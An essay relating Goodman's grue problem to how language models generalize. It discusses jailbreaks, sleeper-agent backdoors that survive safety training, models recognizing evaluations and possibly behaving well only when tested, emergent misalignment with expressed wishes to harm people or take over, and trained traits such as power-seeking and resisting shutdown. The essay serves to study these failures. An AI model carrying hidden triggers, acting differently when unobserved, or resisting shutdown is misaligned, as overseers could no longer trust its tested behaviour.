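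Under Goodman's rules "safe" overrides "saferous", since people have relied on the first word for centuries and on the second hardly at all. But rules like "saferous" have described language models better than "grue" has described emeralds. *Jailbreaks* are prompts that get a model to give answers its training taught it to refuse, and Ebtekar and colleagues think that most of them can be seen as making a condition for the model's safe behavior fail. For example, if every refusal in training answered a plainly worded request, the same request in a simple code might get a dangerous answer. A successful jailbreak violates the hypothesis that the model is always safe, and Goodman's rules then reject that hypothesis, however entrenched the word "safe" is.

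### Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged

It seems natural to respond with more safety training. Bayes' rule shows why that might achieve nothing. For a learner choosing between the two rules, it says:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | safe) / P(data | saferous)

The odds are the probability of "safe" divided by the probability of "saferous". Suppose both rules give each safe answer in training a probability of 0.9. After 1,000 such answers, the probability of the data under each rule is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives exactly 1, so the odds stay where they started, and they would still be there after a million more such examples.

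Suppose we add one safe answer from a situation in which E has failed. The safe rule again gives it a probability of 0.9. If the saferous rule gives it only 0.001, this answer multiplies the odds in favor of the safe rule by 900. The table shows the probability that each of two learners gives to "safe".

| Learner | At the start | After 1,000 examples with E | After one more without E |
|---|---|---|---|
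| Starts out favouring "safe" | 99% | 99% | 99.999% |
| Starts out favouring "saferous" | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Ordinary safety training can even make the saferous rule more probable. Suppose a learner starts with 90% on "always dangerous", 9% on "safe" and 1% on "saferous". The training examples almost eliminate the first rule, which leaves about 90% on "safe" and 10% on "saferous". The odds between "safe" and "saferous" are still nine to one, but the saferous rule is about ten times as probable as before.

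Time helps somewhat if the learner has no particular date in mind. Suppose it gives 50% to "safe" and spreads the other 50% evenly over 1,000 rules, each of which lapses on a different one of the next 1,000 days. After 900 days of safe answers, 900 of those rules have been ruled out, and the total probability of a lapse has dropped to about 9%. But the odds of "safe" against each surviving rule are still 1,000 to one, the same as on the first day.

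### The sleeper agent experiment

Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) uses this argument to interpret an experiment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had built language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Alexander compares these models to someone who starts out believing that grass is grue. Photographs, expert artists and colour-measuring instruments could not change that person's mind before the date in the definition.

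He also presents the objection that the result was built in, and credits its outline to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, and to be racist towards Italians. The developer should not expect a second round of anti-racist training that never mentions Italians to remove the exception. The order of training matters little unless a model is so small that new lessons overwrite old ones, so the two rounds are effectively one lesson with an exception. Ordinary competence also requires remembering exceptions. Someone with one diabetic friend, for example, should not forget the diagnosis after meeting a hundred people who don't have diabetes.

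The objection explains the result well, but the experiment was still worth running. Safety training normally generalizes far beyond its examples, and some researchers had expected it to change the model's behavior even when the trigger was present. No one could have predicted the outcome from Bayes' rule alone, because it depended on how these models generalize.

Another objection is that no model would acquire such a rule unless someone put it there. In a reply that Alexander quotes, Hubinger considers this a fair point about the experiment. But he says that if training can't remove deception once it exists, "the only reason to think you wouldn't get deception is inductive bias arguments", and that anyone unsure of those arguments has little other protection.

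This is hard to dispute for a condition that never fails in training, because both rules fit the data equally well. But if developers suspect that a model's good behaviour depends on the year, they can change the data by adding examples with other years, and the table shows how much difference a single relevant example can make. They depend on inductive bias alone for the conditions they haven't thought of or can't reproduce.

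### How training differs from updating the odds

A Bayesian learner adjusts the probabilities of a list of rules, whereas gradient training adjusts a single set of weights. A weight that affects a network's answers in 2026 may also affect its answers in 2030, so training on examples where both rules agree can change what the network does where they disagree.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let d be 0 while E holds and 1 afterwards, and let the score for a safe answer be

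s = a + b · d

The probability of a safe answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50%. With initial values a = 1 and b = −3, the model answers safely 73% of the time while E holds and 12% of the time afterwards. Every training example has d = 0, so training raises a but never changes b. By the time a reaches 4, the model answers safely 98% of the time while E holds. After E fails, its score is 4 − 3 = 1, so it answers safely 73% of the time, although no training example came from that period.

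A Bayesian who was uncertain about a and b separately would draw a similar conclusion. The unchanged-odds argument is correct, but it compares two fixed rules that make identical predictions. A model that is only partly safe at the start follows neither rule.

The same model shows how a hidden rule can remain after training. If it starts instead with a = 8 and b = −16, it is safe 99.97% of the time while E holds and 0.03% of the time afterwards. Training changes this model very slowly because it makes almost no errors to correct while E holds. Raising a from 8 to 16 would make the model safe half the time after E fails, but with the usual small steps this takes about 160,000 times as much training as raising a from 1 to 4. The deliberately built models were in a similar position, since they already behaved well in the situations that the safety training covered.

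Carry-over in this example depends on how the model is written down. One could give it a separate weight for each period:

s = a · (1 − d) + c · d

With a = 1 and c = −2, this is the same function as the first model. But training now changes only a, so the model stays at 12% after E fails, however long training lasts. The two versions can express the same rules, start from the same rule, and are trained on the same examples. As with the recoding of emeralds, the choice of coordinates determines how they extrapolate.

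It remains unclear how closely training a large network resembles Bayesian inference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite arguments that language models learn in a roughly Bayesian way from the text of a prompt, without any change to their weights. They leave open what the bias found in random weights implies for practical training methods. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent found networks that generalized better than typical random networks that fit the same data, which suggests some caution.

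### Weekdays, languages and capital letters

In practice, safe behaviour usually carries over from one situation to another, as if a large model used the same weights for both. Alexander observes that a model trained to reject racist statements on a Wednesday also rejects them on a Thursday. The training also carries over from English to Spanish, from lower case to capitals, and from well-spelled requests to badly spelled ones. Models even reject insults aimed at an invented people that no training example could have mentioned. He argues that developers could not reliably train a model against racism if the training did not carry over.

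Part of the explanation is that the examples vary. A training set with prompts in twenty languages refutes any rule that lapses outside English. Where the examples don't vary, a network may still treat an English insult and its Spanish translation alike, because it computes many of the same features for both, and safety training then adjusts its response to those features. The weekday may not affect those features at all. (Where a language model's features and earlier preferences come from is a question about its pretraining.)

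Carry-over can also go too far. Alexander mentions unconfirmed reports of models that refused to accept that men are taller than women. A model that ignored every condition would be useless, because the right answer often depends on the date, the language or the person asking. A model has to learn which conditions matter, and its training examples may not contain enough information for that.

### Rules learned from incidental patterns

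Fine-tuning can tie a new behaviour to a detail that its designers considered irrelevant. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They came across it while studying inoculation prompting, a technique that uses conditions on purpose.

The technique, inoculation prompting, is meant for training data that would teach a model a wanted and an unwanted trait together. During training, developers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* gives the example of training answers that are all in Spanish and all in capitals. If the model is trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is gone. Because the instruction already prompts the model to use Spanish, training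 does less to make Spanish a general habit.

Riché and Warncke tested what happens when the added text has nothing to do with either trait. In one experiment, they fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 instructions with answers that showed two traits, such as being playful and in French. For some models, every training prompt included the same irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about bismuth. When a neutral instruction replaced that sentence in testing, these models showed some of the traits more weakly or not at all. They showed neither trait when there was no added instruction. The irrelevant sentence had become part of the rule the models learned, much as E is part of the definition of "saferous".

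Even a small change of wording could matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. When the opening instruction in training named the model and its maker before calling it a helpful assistant, and the one in the test left out the names, the bad behaviour was significantly weaker than when the two instructions matched.

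The effect reversed when the answers were mathematics solutions in Spanish and capitals. Irrelevant sentences then made the traits carry over better to ordinary conversation, and the researchers don't know why. They also used fairly weak models and only one random seed for each result. But in the experiment with French and playful answers, the suppression grew as the training set got larger. Under Bayes' rule, extra examples of the same kind would not have changed the odds between a general and a conditional habit, but these models moved towards the conditional one.

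Varying the incidental text was a partial remedy. With thousands of rewordings of the inoculation instruction, the models regained much of the wanted trait, but in most experiments they also regained some of the unwanted trait. If developers always use the same opening instruction in safety training, the model's refusals might likewise weaken under other instructions. The model could fall back on what it would have done before the safety training, without becoming malicious.

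The relevant condition may also be hard to recognize from a prompt's wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* examines prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour. Similarity in wording to the original training instruction only partly predicted which prompts did this. A prompt was more likely to work if the network's internal activity resembled its response to that instruction. A developer who checks only for similar wording could therefore miss a prompt that is worded differently but produces similar internal activity.

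### Jackson's condition

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson answered Goodman by arguing that people should not project a property that the observed cases would have lacked if nobody had observed them. As Warren (2021) explains in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. The gemologist may therefore project green but not grue.

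The condition fits ordinary reasoning about samples. Diamonds in a jeweller's window glitter because someone has cut and polished them. They would not have glittered otherwise, so they are poor evidence that diamonds in the ground glitter.

Critics reply that a believer in grue can reject the claim about what would have happened, and say instead that the emerald would have been blue if nobody had observed it, and so would still have been grue. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any attempt to prove her wrong assumes the point at issue. Warren answers that people know such things from their whole scientific picture of the world, which they accept because it explains so much. They can legitimately appeal to that picture when someone proposes a new predicate, unless everything is open to doubt at once. This answer moves the problem from one prediction about emeralds to the choice between scientific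 theories, where a determined sceptic can raise it again.

Dorst's version of the objection concerns similarity. Philosophers commonly judge what would have happened by looking at the possible situation most similar to the actual one, and a world where the unobserved stone is blue might seem more similar to a speaker of the grue language. Warren replies that anyone who used "similar" this way would mean something else by it. He adds that someone who projected a version of grue with the date 2020 would expect the next emerald after that date to be blue, and would then see that it was green. This is true, but nobody could have made that observation before 2020.

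### A prompt dated 2030

With a language model, a developer can often test the claim that Jackson's condition relies on. The gemologist can't undo the observation of her emerald, but a developer can take a prompt that got a safe answer, change only its date from 2026 to 2030, and run the same weights again. If the new answer is also safe, the first one didn't depend on the date. If it is dangerous, the developer has found a saferous rule years before it would have lapsed in use.

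Jackson's condition does not always favour "safe". If a model really is saferous, its observed answers would have been dangerous had E failed, but they would still have fitted the saferous rule. A developer who applies the condition to that model would therefore be correct to project "saferous". With emeralds, people can use background science to tell which case they are in. Language models have no comparably well-tested theory, so the developer has to find out by putting questions to the model. She can also add any failures to the training data.

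Testing a suspected condition is easier than searching for an unknown one. A rule could depend on a password of twenty random letters, which has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Many conditions also can't be reproduced, even by someone who suspects them. A language model gets the current date only from its input, so if a rule responds only to the stated date, a tester can trigger it with a false one. But a rule might respond to other signs of the year, such as news events or software versions. Nobody can write a fully convincing prompt from 2030 today, because nobody knows what will have happened by then.

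A condition such as "nobody is testing me" is harder still to reproduce, because it is false in every test, and current models often notice when they are being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and told researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated.

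A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, but that recognition makes good results compatible with two rules. In a test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hid an illicit way to succeed inside a set of difficult hacking exercises. Astra never tried to use it, whereas another OpenAI model did so most of the time. But in about half of the runs, Astra considered in its written reasoning how the exercise would be graded. The result fits both a model that doesn't cheat and one that doesn't cheat when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises reading the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

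Developers can narrow the gap by replaying conversations from real use. An input identical to the original can't reveal that it is a test. This works for a single answer, but when a model acts over many steps, its actions soon differ from those in the recording, and either a simulation or a real system has to respond to them. The model may be able to recognize a simulation, and a dangerous action on a real system would cause actual damage.

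## A language model fine-tuned on old bird names

In 2025 Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for birds. It then answered questions on unrelated subjects, where testers don't usually look for changes, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite the model's statement that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

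At least two rules fit the training data:

- *Old names for birds*: use outdated names for birds, and answer everything else as before.
- *It is the nineteenth century*: answer every question as someone of that period would.

The two rules give the same answers about birds but different answers about the number of states. Most people would expect the model to learn the first rule, which gives old answers about birds and modern answers about everything else. But that rule resembles grue, with a subject in place of Goodman's date. The second rule gives old answers on every subject, so it needs no such exception. However, the first rule changes far fewer of the model's answers, so it is not obvious which one a preference for simplicity would favour. Which rule is correct depends on the purpose. Someone indexing old nature books would want the first, while a museum that needs a Victorian guide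 would want the second.

Training data other than old bird names can produce the same result. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking data sets that would make a small model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and found more than 500. Of these, 85% had the same effect on all five other models they tested. But some of the data sets in their collection lost their side effects when they repeated the fine-tuning, and they note that Betley and colleagues had seen something similar.

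### The persona explanation

Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain the bird result by what a model learns in pretraining. To predict how a speech or a forum discussion continues, a model has to represent the sort of person who is speaking or writing. Later training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. People who use archaic bird names are more likely than others to be living in the nineteenth century, so on this account, training on those names makes the Assistant more like a nineteenth-century person.

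This explanation relies heavily on pretraining. As with the safe and saferous rules, the fine-tuning examples leave the odds between the two rules unchanged. Nineteenth-century writing is plentiful, while hardly any writer is out of date only about birds. If the odds reflect the pretraining text, they favour the nineteenth century before fine-tuning begins.

The same explanation covers *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. In the first known case, also reported by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs with other kinds of incorrect answers, during reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. It identifies "misaligned persona"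 features that researchers could adjust to steer a model towards or away from misalignment. Adjusting the feature that represents a "toxic persona" was particularly effective. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even about something unrelated, could reverse the misalignment.

Marks and colleagues also cite inoculation prompting as evidence. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned, because writing such code on request is not a sign of malice. But Riché and Warncke found that even irrelevant additions to the training prompts could tie a new behaviour to those prompts, which weakens this evidence.

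### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

If pretraining favours the general rule, the narrow one should be harder to learn. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

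They first tried to limit the misalignment to medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Cutting the bad advice to a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = L + λ · D

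- L is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice.
- D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model on other subjects. It is a *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could look narrow because it gave no misaligned answers at first, but it gave them when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. In Goodman's terms, the penalty adds new evidence, because the general rule conflicts with the comparison on other subjects.

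Turner and colleagues then compared the two solutions. In every case they kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small addition to one of its 48 layers. The simplest addition was a list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The other two were small sets of extra weights, of different sizes.

They measured *efficiency* by how low the loss on the bad medical advice could go for an addition of a given size. To do this, they multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors. The narrow solution typically needed a larger addition, and even at its best size its loss was higher than the general solution's.

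To measure *stability*, they replaced part of each addition with noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here x is the trained addition, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. When ε is 0.6, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. A solution whose loss rises less under noise probably has more weight settings around it, as the most common Boolean functions did.

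Finally, Turner and colleagues removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data. The models went back to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, but they do not find this surprising, because the penalty pushes the model in that direction.

It is odd that a generally misaligned model should do better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to do only that. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers offers a tentative explanation. The narrow model has to recognize that a question is medical, and the loss punishes a confident mistake very heavily. Suppose a narrow model gives the "correct" bad word a probability of 0.9 in 99% of cases, but only 0.0001 in the 1% where it fails to recognize a medical question. Its average loss is

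0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 9.21 ≈ 0.20

A general model that always gives the bad word a probability of 0.85 has an average loss of about 0.16, although it does slightly worse in 99% of cases. One commenter objected that language models are very good at telling when a question is medical, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in the training data under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a general disposition may be the easiest way to reproduce that advice.

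The general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one, whereas the green and grue hypotheses fit the evidence equally well before t. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this. In tests of 29 training schedules on one model and one subject, no schedule that matched or lowered the training loss also improved general alignment. The medical examples alone do not explain the general solution's advantage, which comes from the model. The model evidently has an efficient way of being misaligned about everything and no equally efficient way of being misaligned only about medicine. Turner and colleagues trace this to pretraining but do not explain why pretraining should produce such a broad category.

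### Questions near the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona is misleading. If fine-tuning had simply given the model an evil character, its answers should be bad whatever the question. They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful answers to the questions closest to the training prompts by this measure. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

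These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the relation was strongest, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. For comparison, the researchers told ordinary models to act evil, without fine-tuning them. The correlation then averaged only −0.08 across the four models, but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also looked for a common "misalignment direction" in the activity of models trained on different data. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical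 advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

This is good evidence against the idea of a single evil character that appears in every conversation. It is still consistent with pretraining being important, because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. They correspond to Quine's inborn sense of similarity, with pretraining in place of natural selection. The bird result is harder to explain by distance. A question about the number of American states is not obviously close to a question about birds, so the explanation would have to identify what the two have in common inside the model.

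### Categories that pretraining leaves ready for use

Pretraining is the nearest thing to entrenchment in a language model. It happens before fine-tuning and makes the model favour some categories over others, a preference that doesn't need support from the fine-tuning data.

Several findings support the comparison. Marks and colleagues report that tools built to separate a pretrained model's activity into features usually still work after the model is trained further, which suggests that further training mostly reuses existing categories. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) concerns relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A model holds a relation linearly if roughly the same simple transformation leads from every country to its capital. Across 17 relations, how linear a relation was before fine-tuning had a correlation of about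 0.87, averaged over the models, with how well fine-tuning on it generalized. The way a pretrained model represents a relation is therefore a good guide to whether it will generalize from new examples.

Goodman's idea of an *overhypothesis*, a generalization about which generalizations hold, helps explain how a few bird names could support a conclusion about the number of states. For example, "every bag in this shop contains marbles of a single colour" does not specify the colour in any bag, but it lets us infer the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. As *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) recounts, Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the idea into a hierarchical Bayesian model in 2007. The model learns about particular bags and about bags in general at the same time.

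A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose there are two overhypotheses, equally likely at first:

- *Uniform*: each bag is either all black or all white, with equal chances.
- *Mixed*: each marble is black or white with equal chances, whatever bag it is in.

Someone draws five marbles from each of ten bags and finds only one colour in each bag. The uniform hypothesis gives these draws a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, and the mixed hypothesis gives them 2⁻⁵⁰. The odds in favour of uniform bags are therefore 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to one. If the first marble from an eleventh bag is black, the next is almost certain to be black too. Without the first ten bags, the probability of a second black marble would be only 75%.

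Children seem to learn in a similar way. In a study that the 2026 paper describes, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape. They then used shape to extend other new names to objects they had never seen. This preference for shape could account for some of the difference between people and image classifiers.

For a language model, documents may take the place of bags. Nearly every document comes from a single period, and its vocabulary, facts and bird names all reflect that period. Learning this uniformity would help a model predict text, and a few old bird names would then be enough to shift its answers about the number of states. Similarly, people who deliberately give dangerous medical advice probably do not give excellent advice about everything else. This explanation of the fine-tuned models is a conjecture, and networks trained to predict sequences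 may not form overhypotheses at all. The title of the 2026 paper refers to a learner that retrieves familiar examples without forming overhypotheses.

Overhypotheses do not remove the riddle either. If all the specimens of a kind of gem observed before t were green, they were also all grue. These observations therefore support "each kind of gem is uniform in colour" and "each kind of gem is uniform with respect to grue and bleen" equally well. Goodman would have to use entrenchment again to choose between them.

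Another finding fits entrenchment badly. A predicate's past projections can only accumulate, so its entrenchment should never suddenly fall. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned copies of a model, taken from different points in its pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. The researchers suspect that the internal representations on which generalization depends can suddenly break and recover. If so, the effect of fine-tuning depends on the current state of the weights, which is not a running total of what the model has done.

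### Twenty-four traits

If pretraining alone determined the side effects of encouraging a trait in a given model, those effects should be much the same however one encourages the trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They used 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and care for animals, and three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the pretrained version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time and measured changes in the other 23.

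The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on 50 written answers that displayed the trait. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers, another model scored them for the trait, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, they tried instructing a model to show the trait, or giving it eight examples in the prompt.

For each pair of traits, the researchers calculated the *spillover*, the change in trait B after raising trait A. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait. The table shows how well various predictors ranked the spillovers from supervised fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

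| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of raising other traits in the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

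The reinforcement learning result is the hardest to explain by history alone. The same model responded differently to the two training methods, and its side effects under one method were better predicted by a different model trained the same way than by its own results under the other method. The comparison is not entirely fair, because all three models trained on the same written answers in supervised fine-tuning, while each trained on its own answers in reinforcement learning. Some of the 0.71 may therefore come from shared data. The researchers also ran each combination only once. But even if the data explain the whole difference, pretraining alone does not determine the side effects.

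Other results in the study suggest that pretraining has a lasting influence. Many changes occurred whichever trait Hunter and colleagues raised, and they call these changes *drift*. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the traits towards their levels in the pretrained version, with a correlation of 0.88. Fine-tuning for almost any trait seems to partly reverse the effects of the developer's later training.

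The study only partly supports the persona explanation. Traits changed together in ways that partly resemble human personality. But training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Training them to claim sentience made them more prone to self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona model is on the right track but far from complete, in particular because it does not explain why the training method matters.

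Which part of the network changes matters too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about another. When training could change every layer, the two rates usually followed nearly the same line in all five models:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

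The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Changing the penalty on large weights hardly altered the slope β, although such a penalty could decide between rival rules for the networks f and g.

Training only some of the layers did change the slope. The slope from medical advice to home-repair advice was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose training raises unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%, and unsafe repair answers start at 16%. Unsafe repair answers would then rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one. The models' histories are the same in both cases. However, sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user, spread almost completely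 to new subjects whichever layers they trained.

Some of these effects may occur only with very uniform training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found traces of the fine-tuning subject in a model's activity even while it processed unrelated web text. After training on false facts about baking, for example, the traces included the word "culinary". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor guides to the broader training that commercial models receive.

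People are not good at predicting such side effects from the data. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read training sets and choose one behaviour, from a list of eight, that each set would produce. They were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets produced several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, but much of its success came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets produced. In just 57% of trials, it picked the behaviour that the set was designed to produce.

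Goodman did not intend his measure to be difficult to apply, and anyone who speaks English can tell that "green" has a longer record of use than "grue". If neither experts nor Claude Opus 5.5 can reliably predict a language model's preferences from the corresponding record, then that record mainly explains preferences after someone has observed them. The failed forecasts suggest that general knowledge of what people say and do is a poor substitute for that record. They do not show that pretraining is unimportant, because the forecasters had not read the pretraining data.

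### Whose projections?

Entrenchment depends on how often a predicate has been projected, but the frequency of a word or style in pretraining data only shows how often other people wrote it. The network made none of the predictions in that text, and many of the sentences are not predictions. For example, a historian who describes the belief that illness comes from bad air adds to the text about bad air without projecting anything.

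One reply is that pretraining consists of projection. At each step the network uses patterns from earlier text to assign probabilities to the next word, before training compares them with the word that follows. A network that is given half of an old letter and assigns high probability to more old-fashioned spelling extends a regularity from observed cases to an unobserved one. By the end of pretraining it has done this a vast number of times. On this view, the network's record consists of its own projections, and the text only provided occasions for making them.

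The network also differs less from other people than it seems to. The gemologist inherits the word "green" from a community that projected it for centuries before she was born, much as a network inherits its categories from the people who wrote its training text. Goodman did not require her to have projected the word herself.

Even on this reply, Goodman's record of past projections differs from the network's. Goodman counts projections whether or not they succeeded, but pretraining changes the weights to make errors less likely, so a pattern that the network projected often and wrongly should lose influence. A category can therefore be well entrenched by Goodman's measure without being the one a network projects. "Bad medical advice" is an ordinary category for people, who have long warned one another about bad doctors without concluding that bad doctors want to rule the world, but Turner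 and colleagues had to add a penalty before their model would keep to that category.
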